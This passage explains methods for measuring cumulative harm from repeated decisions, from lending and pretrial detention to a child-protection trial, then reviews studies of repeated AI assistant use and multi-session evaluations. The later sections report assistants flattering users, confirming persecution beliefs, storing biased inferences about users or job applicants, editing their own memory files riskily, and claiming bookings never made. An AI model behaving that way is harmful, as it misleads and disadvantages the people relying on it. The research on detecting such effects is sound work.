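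Epidemiologists call this problem time-varying confounding affected by earlier treatment. Evidence for Action's *Time-Varying Confounding* describes it in a study of housing subsidies and child development. A family's income affects both whether it later gets a subsidy and how its children develop, but an earlier subsidy may already have changed that income.

Comparing people with equal scores can also create a false difference. Suppose family money helps people reach a high score and separately adds to their savings. People who reach a high score despite being refused the first loan are then more likely to have family money than high scorers who got the loan. The refused high scorers may therefore have more savings, which makes the refusal look harmless or even helpful.

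### Robins's methods

The epidemiologist James Robins developed a family of methods for this problem. The *g-formula* calculates the average outcome if everyone received a given series of decisions. For two rounds, with decisions a₀ and a₁ and an intermediate score z, it is

average outcome = Σ (average outcome among people with a₀, z and a₁) × (share with score z after a₀)

where the sum runs over the possible scores. In the example, high scorers accepted twice have $4,000 and low scorers accepted twice have $2,000. After a first acceptance, 80% of people are high scorers, so the average is 0.8 × $4,000 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $3,600. For two refusals it is 0.4 × $3,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $1,800. The difference is the true effect. The formula works because it uses the scores that people have after the first decision, before the second lender selects among them.

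*Inverse probability weighting* gives the same answer by weighting each person by one divided by the probability of the decision they received, given their history. Among people accepted twice, the 720 high scorers each had a 90% chance of the second acceptance, so they count as 720 / 0.9 = 800 people. The 60 low scorers had a 30% chance and count as 200. The weighted group again contains 80% high scorers, and its average savings are $3,600. Among people refused twice, the same calculation counts the 40 high scorers as 400 people and the 420 low scorers as 600, with average savings of $1,800.

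*An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) shows the same pattern with invented data on a million patients with HIV. Doctors can treat each patient at the start and again later, and the amount of virus in the blood influences the second treatment. Treating patients both times raises their count of a type of immune cell by 50 per cubic millimetre. Ordinary regression gives 60.9 if it leaves out the virus measurement and 42.6 if it includes it. The g-formula, inverse probability weighting and a third method from the same family all give 50.0.

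These methods rest on three assumptions:

- *Consistency* means that a decision in the data is the same thing as the decision in the policy under study. A loan at 9% interest does not show what a loan at 40% would do.
- *Sequential exchangeability* means that, at each round, among people with the same recorded history, the decision is unrelated to how they would have fared under either decision. It fails if a loan officer turns down someone who seems ill and the file does not mention the illness.
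- *Positivity* means that people with every recorded history had some chance of each decision.

Automated decisions may make exchangeability more plausible, because a complete log can contain every input the software used, but they often make positivity less plausible. If the second lender accepted nobody below a fixed cut-off, an analyst could not learn from its records how a loan affects those applicants, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The lender could solve this by accepting a few applicants below the cut-off at random. An analyst could also compare people just above and just below the cut-off, but the result would apply only to people near it.

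The methods can still work when some causes are hidden. In the HIV example, they work even though an unmeasured factor affects both the virus level and the final outcome, because that factor does not directly influence the treatments. Family money would likewise cause no problem if lenders reacted only to the score.

When histories are long, a few unusual cases could determine the result. Someone accepted ten times with a 30% chance each time would count as 1 / 0.3¹⁰, or about 169,000 people. Estimates are usually steadier for a policy close to the existing one, because most of the histories it would produce are not so improbable under the existing policy.

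Real records also contain too many variables to rely on simple proportions, so analysts use statistical models. UC Davis' *G-Methods for Time-Varying Treatments* explains that the g-formula needs correct models of the outcome and of each intermediate variable, while weighting needs correct models of the decisions. Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches and can give valid estimates even when one set of models is wrong.

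### Pretrial detention and later work

When a decision-maker knows things that the records omit, an analyst can look for decisions that depended partly on chance. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) uses bail hearings in Philadelphia and Miami, where courts assign cases to bail judges almost at random and some judges detain more defendants than others.

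Directly comparing detained and released defendants would be misleading because the two groups already differed before their arrest. *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) reports that defendants held for at least three days had earned an average of $4,524 in the year before their arrest, compared with $7,223 for those released sooner. Comparing all the defendants of strict judges with all those of lenient judges avoids this problem. Suppose strict judges detain 60% of their defendants and lenient judges detain 50%, and that 39% of the strict judges' defendants and 40% of the lenient judges' defendants later have jobs. If the judges differ only in how many people they detain, 10 extra detentions per 100 defendants leave one fewer person employed. Detention therefore lowers the chance of employment by 10 percentage points for people whose detention depends on the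 judge.

The assigned judge is an *instrument*, a source of variation that must be associated with the decision, affect the outcome only through that decision, and share no causes with the outcome. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) emphasises that data can confirm only the first condition. Near-random assignment supports the assumption of no shared causes. It is more doubtful that the judge affects the outcome only through detention, because a strict judge may also set higher bail for defendants who are released. Many of them borrow the money from bail bond companies, which typically keep a fee of 10% to 20% of the bail. Some of the apparent effect of detention could therefore be an effect of bail.

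The researchers linked more than 300,000 defendants arrested between 2007 and 2014 to federal tax records. The table shows outcomes three to four years after arrest, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Average among detained defendants | Estimated effect of detention | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any formal earnings | 37.8% | −9.4 points | −20.6 to +1.8 |
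| Any earned income tax credit | 23.3% | −10.5 points | −20.1 to −0.9 |
| Any unemployment insurance | 6.4% | −1.3 points | −7.8 to +5.2 |
| Formal earnings per year | $5,887 | −$948 | −$3,159 to +$1,263 |

The strongest evidence that detention pushes people out of formal work comes from the tax credit, which goes to low earners. The employment estimate also suggests this but is less certain, and the effect on earnings could be anything from a small gain to a large loss.

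Detention also changes the next official decision. The American Economic Association's research summary *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018) reports that release after the bail hearing lowers the probability of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer defendants plead guilty. The harm compounds if a conviction then makes it harder to find work. Dobbie and Yang consider the employment results consistent with the stigma of a conviction, but comparing bail judges does not separate that stigma from the effect of losing a job while in jail.

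They also estimated a total loss of about $29,000 per person by adding the yearly losses in earnings, unemployment insurance and tax credits and assuming that each would stay constant over a working life. The 95% range for each of the three losses includes zero, and nobody followed the defendants for that long. The $29,000 is therefore better read as an illustration of how yearly losses add up than as a measurement of lifetime harm.

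The estimates apply only to defendants whom some judges would release and others would detain. The usual interpretation also assumes that a stricter judge would detain everyone a more lenient judge would. This assumption fails if one judge is harsher on drug charges and another on assault. Dobbie and Yang acknowledge that it is unlikely to hold exactly, though the estimates are still a meaningful average under a weaker version of it.

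Differences between judges also have to be large enough to give a precise estimate. *Causal Inference*, for example, uses cigarette prices in people's state of birth as an instrument for the effect of quitting smoking on weight. Prices changed the share who quit by only 6 percentage points, and the estimated gain of 2.4 kg had a 95% confidence interval from −36.5 to 41.3 kg.

When a single automated system makes every decision, researchers can't use differences in leniency between decision-makers as an instrument, because the system normally gives identical files the same answer. They could instead use the date an agency replaced one model with another, but only if nothing else that affects the outcome changed at about the same time.

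### Keeping people in the same group

An organisation that controls a system can create random variation itself. In a long-run randomised *holdout*, it keeps a random group of people under the old policy while everyone else gets the new one, and compares the groups after months or years. The difference includes the effects of repetition and compounding, and the analyst can measure it without knowing which scores or records carried the effect.

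To measure cumulative effects, the organisation has to randomise people rather than individual decisions. If it tossed a coin at each of ten decisions, 99.8% of people would experience both policies, leaving hardly anyone in whom to measure the effect of ten decisions under one policy. Grimon and Mills identify this weakness in an earlier trial of a child protection tool. That trial assigned the tool to teams by day, so when someone reported a comparison-group family again, the team handling the report often had the tool.

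A holdout can still miss feedback. If a new hiring screen helps some applicants get jobs that would otherwise have gone to people in the holdout, the comparison counts the transfer twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. A new model that learns from both groups' records will also develop differently than it would if it made all the decisions. Randomising whole towns or employers reduces both problems but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

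### A field experiment in child protection

Grimon and Mills ran a trial with these features in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to review reports of possible abuse or neglect, and they send an investigator in about 30% of cases. For roughly half of families, chosen at random, the team could consult an algorithm that scored each child from 1 to 20 to predict whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The score relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

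The main analysis covers 4,681 children. The average child was the subject of 2.2 reports during the trial, and a family kept its original assignment if someone reported it again. The trial therefore compares a series of decisions made with the tool to a series made without it.

Keeping families in their groups was difficult. A software error overwrote some assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children. Another 80 children moved from the comparison group to the tool group when families with different assignments merged. A faulty correction also made some large groups of siblings more likely to get the tool, so the researchers adjusted for the number of siblings in their analysis.

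The researchers measured harm with hospital records from the whole state, so that children would stay in the data if their families moved to another county. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, starting 30 days after the first report. They combined the counts into a person-level index, on which a child with many visits of several kinds scores much higher than a child with a single visit.

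Access to the algorithm lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child (p = 0.068). All six kinds of visit became less frequent, though none of the changes was significant at the 5% level. The clearest difference was among the children with the most harm. Without the tool, 1.5% of children fell into the worst 1% of the whole sample, and access cut that share by about 60% (p = 0.004).

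The researchers registered the separate hospital outcomes in advance, but not the combined index or the analysis of the worst 1%. Other ways of combining the visits gave similar results, with p-values between about 0.05 and 0.10. The evidence that the tool reduced harm is therefore fairly good but not overwhelming.

Teams seem to have chosen better which children to investigate when they had the tool, but on grounds other than a high score. They investigated about as many families with the tool as without it, and did not investigate children with high scores more often, so an evaluator who looked only at decisions could easily have concluded that the tool did nothing. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6% otherwise. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower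 with the tool. Teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often, which suggests that the score drew attention to a family's history and left more time for the new allegation.

The point estimates suggest that the tool narrowed disparities in harm. In the table, the gap is how much higher the harm index was for each group than for other children.

| Group | Gap without the tool | Change in gap with the tool | 95% range of the change | p-value |
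|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 0.38 | −0.23 | −0.97 to +0.51 | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children | 0.18 | −0.15 | −0.37 to +0.07 | 0.16 |
| Girls | 0.09 | −0.07 | −0.16 to +0.01 | 0.10 |
| Children in families receiving food stamps | 0.11 | −0.06 | −0.15 to +0.03 | 0.17 |

These changes amount to reductions of 55% to 82%, but none is statistically significant. The result for Black children is especially uncertain because the sample contained only 170 of them. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint test across the four groups, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a software error. They still argue that, for someone with no prior view about the size of the effect, the data make it unlikely that the other three gaps widened.

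The tool may also have changed who was investigated. In the main regression, among children with below-median scores, Black children's chance of being investigated exceeded other children's by about 43 percentage points without the tool and by about 2 points with it. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. In the preregistered analysis, the change was smaller and not statistically significant.

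Social workers made every decision in the trial, so it does not show what an automated screen would do. Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, it did not clearly do better than social workers who had the tool, and it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children.

### Short-term proxies

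Analysts often use an early measure as a proxy for a later outcome, because waiting years for the outcome is expensive and the system may have changed by the time the results arrive. In the two-round lending example, the credit score would work well. An analyst could observe that the first loan raises the share of high scorers by 40 percentage points, and take from older records the 60-point difference in acceptance between high and low scorers. The analyst could then multiply the two to predict the 24-point effect before anyone applies to the second lender.

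This prediction is correct only because the first decision affects the second entirely through the score. Suppose the second lender also sees the earlier refusal and lowers the refused applicants' chances by 10 points. Their acceptance rate falls to 44%, and the true effect becomes 34 points, but the proxy still predicts 24. The prediction also fails if the second lender changes how it uses scores, or if the older link between scores and acceptance partly reflects something else, such as family money.

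The Colorado trial shows how a convenient proxy for harm can mislead. Child protection agencies already record whether someone reports a family again, so new reports would have been an easy measure to use. Access to the tool reduced new reports by only about 5%, which was not statistically significant. Reports from the police, which tend to be more reliable, fell by 12.5% (p = 0.20), while reports from educators rose by 7.6% (p = 0.47). Grimon and Mills regard new reports as a noisy measure of harm because they depend partly on who is watching a family.

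### People who disappear from the data

Loss to follow-up can hide cumulative harm if the people who fared worst are the hardest to find. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people. A year later, the 400 with high scores have $3,000 each in savings and the 600 with low scores have $1,000 each, an average of $1,800. If half of the low scorers move away and can't be traced, the average among the remaining 700 is $2,143, and refusal looks less damaging than it was.

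Weighting can correct this, as it does for selective decisions. Low scorers had a 50% chance of staying in the data, so each remaining one counts twice, and the average returns to $1,800. Analysts can multiply these weights by the weights for the decisions. The correction assumes that the low scorers who left resemble those who stayed. If people left because they had lost their homes, the weighted average will still be too high.

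Administrative records reduce the problem because people do not have to answer a survey. The tax data in the detention study cover everyone who has ever had a Social Security number, including people in prison. The researchers treated anyone with no reported income as having earned nothing. This keeps people in the study who would otherwise drop out, but it counts someone who works for cash or has moved abroad as having no earnings. In Colorado, hospital data ended in June 2022, so the last families to join the trial had only about three months of follow-up. This may be why the tool had no visible effect on the last quarter of children to enter. Among those who entered in the first year, the estimated reduction was slightly larger, at 0.06 standard deviations.

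When analysts cannot tell why people are missing, they can substitute extreme values for the missing data and check whether the conclusion still holds. Grimon and Mills did this for the 80 children who changed groups. When they assumed that these children had no harmful hospital visits, the estimated effect of the tool shrank from 0.050 to 0.041 standard deviations and the p-value rose to 0.10. When they assumed that the same children were near the top of the harm scale, the estimate grew to 0.140.

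## What repeated use of AI assistants does to the same users

An AI assistant decides how much help to give a user, how thoroughly to check an answer, whether to accept the user's account of a quarrel, whether to refuse a request, and whether to suggest seeing a doctor. These choices are smaller than a child protection team's decision whether to investigate a family. That decision goes on file, but hardly anyone records the assistant's choices as decisions, and users seldom know what it would have told somebody else. The choices still form a decision history, spread over many *encounters*, meaning sessions or tasks in which the user deals with the assistant.

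A difference in error rates that is too small to notice in one conversation can add up over many. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of one user's questions wrong and 7% of another's, perhaps because the second user writes in a dialect it handles less well. If each asks 500 questions a year, the first gets about 25 wrong answers and the second about 35. Neither user could detect the gap from experience, because chance alone typically shifts a yearly total by about five. A tester who tried 100 questions in each dialect would expect 5 errors in one and 7 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How much the ten extra errors matter depends on what they were about and whether the user acted on them.

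People often act on an AI assistant's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 people talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had. Well-being by then was about the same in both groups.

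The trial covers a single encounter, but it shows how a rate per message can understate the share of people affected. A filter checked every reply and replaced harmful ones before participants saw them. Reviewers later judged that 0.09% of the assistant's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or nearly 1% of the sample, would have received at least one of these messages.

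### Trials lasting several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different modes, such as text or voice, and to different kinds of conversation. In the updated report, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse, but Li and colleagues point out that the researchers did not randomise the amount of use. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how participants would have fared without one.

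*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that varied the assistant's behaviour more sharply. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". The warmer ones joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones on scales from 0 to 100.

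| Measure | Warmer minus colder, on average | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points | The advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | Measured only at the start and end |

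People became more attached to the warmer versions while enjoying them less. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so the increase may be a reaction to the ending more than a steady build-up. The effect was largest for moderately warm versions, and the warmest one put some people off.

The best evidence that repetition mattered comes from a separate group of 1,506 people who had one conversation and answered questions a month later. In that group, a warmer version of the AI made no significant difference to how much people wanted AI companionship in the future. Something in the further weeks of conversation seems to have produced the effect, although people were not randomly assigned between the studies.

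None of this measurably improved or worsened mental health. The estimated effect of a warmer version on emotional health was zero, with a 95% range of 0.05 standard deviations either way, and the effect on social health was also close to zero. Conversations with warmer versions improved people's mood, but by less as the weeks went on. Participants assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional-topics group did no worse than people who had only one conversation, so talking about politics may have done more good.

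Kirk and colleagues also measured how each participant changed over time. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version of the AI instead of a colder one. The pattern may be an early sign of dependence, but it is not enough to diagnose it.

Besides being warm, an assistant can please users through *sycophancy*, or telling them what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) divided 1,364 Americans into four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day. The assistant was sycophantic in one group, neutral in another and challenging in the third. The fourth group had no assistant. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction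 with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The sycophantic group had also become almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends or family.

The group using the sycophantic assistant showed no significant drop in time spent with other people, in feeling understood by them or in humility about their own opinions. These results suggest that people changed how they judged their relationships, with no sign yet that they withdrew from them. The assistant kept no record of earlier conversations, so any cumulative effect was in the users.

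Harm could compound if taking one problem to an AI makes people more likely to take the next one to an AI too. In the short experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had just shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. But they made that choice immediately after the conversation, and the preference may fade within days.

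Two further trials found little effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for three weeks. They found no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. However, a trial of this size could easily miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

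In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a profile from a survey, and a third had no personal information about the user. Closeness to the AI rose by about 0.15 points a day in all three groups, and neither kind of personalisation changed the rate or made people accept more impossible suggestions. After the five days, people who had used the version with memory or the one without personal information were less comfortable asking other humans for advice, but those who had used the version with the survey profile were not. No group went without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the advice and how much from answering the same questions every day.

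### A year of use

Controlled trials of this kind typically last weeks (*Long-term Measurements*, 2026), so evidence about longer periods comes mainly from surveys. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to fictional or custom-made characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. Through this sustained use, people whose early use was one standard deviation more intense had later well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower.

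The researchers attribute most of the link to less time spent with other people. They measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the order of events is uncertain. Someone whose close friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for company. The survey also lost 63% of its original participants, who may have fared better or worse than those who stayed.

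*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports a follow-up of 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment in which some of them used an assistant for at least ten minutes a day to talk about stress, personal struggles and similar matters. During the experiment, these users became more attached to the assistant but reported no measurable rise in dependence. At the follow-up, people who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for work, fun, company or escape, had more trouble controlling their use and keeping it from interfering with their lives. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for more of this link than frequent use did. Of the personal characteristics tested, including loneliness and impulsivity, only age was reliably associated with problematic use.

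These results may help identify people at risk, but they do not show that anyone's problems grew, because Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end. Their review of earlier work also describes benefits. AI companions can reduce loneliness for a while, and chatbots designed for clinical use have reduced depression and distress, although their long-term effects remain uncertain.

One study they describe comes closer to showing harm that compounds. For a year, researchers followed cancer specialists who worked with AI and found that an immediate improvement in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment. Testing each answer would detect the improvement but miss the loss, which would appear only when a specialist had to work without the AI or catch one of its mistakes.

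Users may also carry the effects of one system to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 people who already had an AI companion used an unfamiliar study chatbot once a week for four weeks. Their views of their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new one. A company that examines only its own logs could not detect the effects a new user brought from another system.

### What separate conversations can show

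Logs cover far more people than any trial. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used other Claude models to look for signs that a conversation could *disempower* the user by distorting their view of reality, replacing their moral judgment or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

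The most common serious problem was a severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, the assistant repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of problem appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. That figure is probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

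The researchers argue that repeated instances compound, because a person who acts on a false belief ends up in circumstances shaped by it. They could not test this because they analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons. Suppose everyone has 500 conversations a year and 0.076% of them carry severe potential for distortion. If those conversations fall at random, about 32% of users will have at least one in a year. If they always fall on the same users, only about one person in 1,300 is affected, but in every conversation they have. The data are compatible with either extreme, although rates were higher where users showed vulnerability or strong attachment, which suggests some concentration.

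Single conversations do contain some of a user's history with an assistant. Many of the worst ones ran to dozens of exchanges, and in most of the groups of similar conversations that the researchers examined for distorted beliefs, the problem escalated as the conversation went on. This pattern is within a single conversation, so it doesn't show whether the user came back the next day.

In the logs, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its next model on such ratings may therefore reinforce the behaviour that users later regret. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed.

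Unequal treatment is harder to find in a log, because no two users ask exactly the same things. In 2024 OpenAI avoided this problem by changing only the user's name and comparing ChatGPT's answers to the same request. It called the subject *first-person fairness*, meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot. The overall quality of answers did not differ with the gender or race that a name suggested, and fewer than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. The method gives good evidence that a name changed a particular answer, but it does not follow users over time. A user has the same name in every encounter, so even a rare difference can recur for the same people. An assistant with a memory may also store a user's income, illnesses and opinions, any of which could lead it to treat them differently.

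### Memory and the same user

An assistant's memory can make a single mistake persist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term *memory bias* for an inference that an agent draws once, such as "likely low income", and carries into every later interaction. A user who asked about cheap flats for a friend might then get cautious financial advice for years. No official record contains the error, so asking to correct one's records would not fix it. The harm comes from repetition, but the user may never receive a refusal that reveals the problem.

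Most experiments on memory have tested whether it makes models more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared answers with and without a memory profile of the user. In its regressions, a positive coefficient means the profile made a model agree with the user more.

| Model | Coefficient for a memory profile | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | Yes |
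| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.33 | Yes |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 0.16 | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.03 | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.06 | No |

GPT 5.1 became slightly less sycophantic when given invented conversations instead of a profile, so memory does not always increase sycophancy. All five models have successors, so the figures are weak evidence about any current product.

The form of the memory matters too. Many systems store short notes extracted from conversations instead of the full text. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that replacing the chat history with such notes multiplied the rate of sycophancy by 2.38 on scientific questions and by 1.55 on moral ones. In the standard memory set-up, models gave in to the user on 3.9% of scientific questions and 31.2% of moral ones. The researchers suspected that the notes leave out qualifications, but sycophancy did not rise steadily as they compressed the conversations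 further.

In *PersistBench* (2026), switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested. The models still failed about 30% of the time with memory off. The grading program had access to the stored beliefs even when the model did not, so it may have counted some chance agreement as sycophancy.

A long conversation might have the same effect as a stored profile. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment with 80,433 trials on six models, in which longer conversations reliably increased sycophancy only in the smaller models. The conversation's content mattered much more than its length, and models behaved differently after a history full of agreement than after one full of corrections. If that holds for real users, an assistant that has gone along with someone for months may become less likely to correct them, which would compound the harm.

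An assistant that agrees with everything could make a user almost certain of a false idea. Suppose the user starts out thinking the idea is as likely to be true as false, and assumes that the assistant is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreeing reply then doubles the odds, and after five the user is 97% sure, even though the replies contained no information about whether the idea is true. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated such conversations with users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Runaway false beliefs became much rarer when the simulated users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but sycophancy still generally did more damage than honest errors alone would have. The study did not test real people, who can also check an idea with a friend.

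None of these tests followed users over time to see whether a more sycophantic memory left them worse off. Trials that gave people an assistant with memory mostly found that the memory had no effect. Kirk and colleagues' participants clearly noticed when the AI remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but their mental health was no different. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people gradually disclosed more to the version with memory but did not report doing so. Memory may be fairly harmless for most people over a few weeks. But the trials were poorly suited to finding the harm that the model tests suggest, because an assistant stores few mistaken beliefs during a month of short chats and has little time to act on them.

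The risk is different when an agent uses its memory to judge somebody other than its user. For example, a recruiter might tell an agent that the last two older hires struggled with new software, and the agent might store the remark and then rank older applicants lower for every vacancy. Little evidence exists yet on how recruiting agents with memory treat the same applicants over time, but *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) addresses the underlying problem and describes two defences. One is a standing instruction to disregard stereotypes and judge only qualifications and facts. In the other, a second program inspects each memory as the agent retrieves it and attaches a warning if it looks biased, for example if it assumes that mental flexibility declines with age. Both depend on a model recognising the bias. Applicants can't point it out because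 they see only their rejections, not the memory of the recruiter's agent.

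## How evaluations could follow people across encounters with assistants and agents

Tests of AI assistants often begin each conversation with an empty memory and a user who has no past. To detect cumulative harm, an evaluator has to carry over both the assistant's memory and the user's circumstances from one encounter to the next. The evaluator can do this safely only with simulated users before release, but real users can take part afterward if they agree.

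### Fifty sessions with simulated pairs

A test before release could work in five steps.

1. Write a profile of a user with a job, debts, a state of health, a way of writing and a list of problems that will come up over 50 sessions.
2. Copy the profile and change one attribute, such as dialect or age.
3. Run both copies through all 50 sessions without resetting anything. If the assistant talks one of them out of claiming a benefit in session 8, that user has less money in session 9.
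4. Score every reply, then score the end state, meaning each user's savings, debts and unclaimed benefits, and whatever the assistant has stored about them.
5. Repeat the test with pairs of identical copies. Their histories will also drift apart by chance, and a gap between the altered pairs counts only if it is larger than that.

The end state matters because small differences in each session can add up. Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance per session of wrongly noting that one kind of user is bad with money, a 2% chance for another kind, and never deletes the note. After 50 sessions, about 40% of the first kind of user and 64% of the second have the note in their file. A tester who wiped the memory after each session would find only a gap of one percentage point.

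Several recent benchmarks already keep some of this history.

| Benchmark | What carries over | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| *MultiSessionCollab* | The agent's notes on a user's preferences | Task success, conversation length and user effort in each session |
| *From Recall to Forgetting* | A memory that changes over a week, a month or a quarter | Answers to questions that depend on the memory |
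| *Momento* | The user's goals, preferences and hidden state | The reply, the tools used and the final state of the database |
| *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* | The agent's memory and the state of the apps it uses | Each step, the finished work and what the agent retrieves from memory |

*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) criticises earlier tests for checking whether an agent could recall past conversations but not whether this helped the user later. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) records the full memory before and after every session, so a tester can find the session in which a false belief entered. Its quarterly histories average about 1,170 memory operations. *Momento* (2026) passes an agent only if the reply, the tools and the database are all correct, which catches an agent that confirms a booking it never made. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) has a test set of 20 users and 500 sessions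 and does not correct the memory or the apps between sessions, so a mistake in one session carries over to the next.

These benchmarks mainly measure whether an agent is useful. An evaluator looking for cumulative harm would have to add matched pairs and measure outcomes such as money or health. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides part of what is missing, with a simulation in which users act in a shared world and some consequences arrive later.

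*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. The researchers simulated children and adolescents talking to six models over 12,960 person-days, updated each user's psychological state throughout, and scored 24 kinds of risk. Short tests systematically underestimated the risks, and the estimate became stable only after 140 turns of conversation. Even then it could be wrong, because stability shows only that more simulation would not change the estimate.

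An agent's stored memory can become unsafe without anyone attacking it. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) found that ordinary conversations led personalised agents to make risky changes to their own stored files, mostly memory files. For Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4, these conversations caused nearly as much harm as the strongest deliberate attempt to plant something. Fifty conversations based on real users' chats caused less harm than the invented ones, but they caused some in every model. The researchers reset the agent after each conversation, so they measured the harm from each one separately, not how it would accumulate over a year.

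### Panels and holdouts after release

A consenting panel is a group of users who let researchers link their encounters and ask them questions at intervals. Li and colleagues recommend measuring people before they start, assessing them repeatedly, and separating what the system does, how people use it, and what happens to them. For example, a study might find that an assistant agrees more often, that users ask it for advice more often, or that users are less happy with their friends. These are different findings, and the first two are not harms in themselves.

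OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial with over 300 college students in which access to a tutoring mode raised microeconomics scores by about 15% but made no clear difference in neuroscience. An exam score doesn't show whether such gains last, so OpenAI developed automatic graders that track how the same learner's persistence, engagement and planning change over time, alongside standard tests of memory and critical thinking. Researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford are studying the system with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months, in the largest panel under way. Because OpenAI built both the graders and the product under study, exam results and classroom observations from the schools would be a valuable check.

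A panel shows how users change but not whether the assistant caused the change. To test this, a company could use a long-run holdout of the kind described earlier, for instance by leaving memory off for a random group of consenting users for a year.

### How many people a comparison needs

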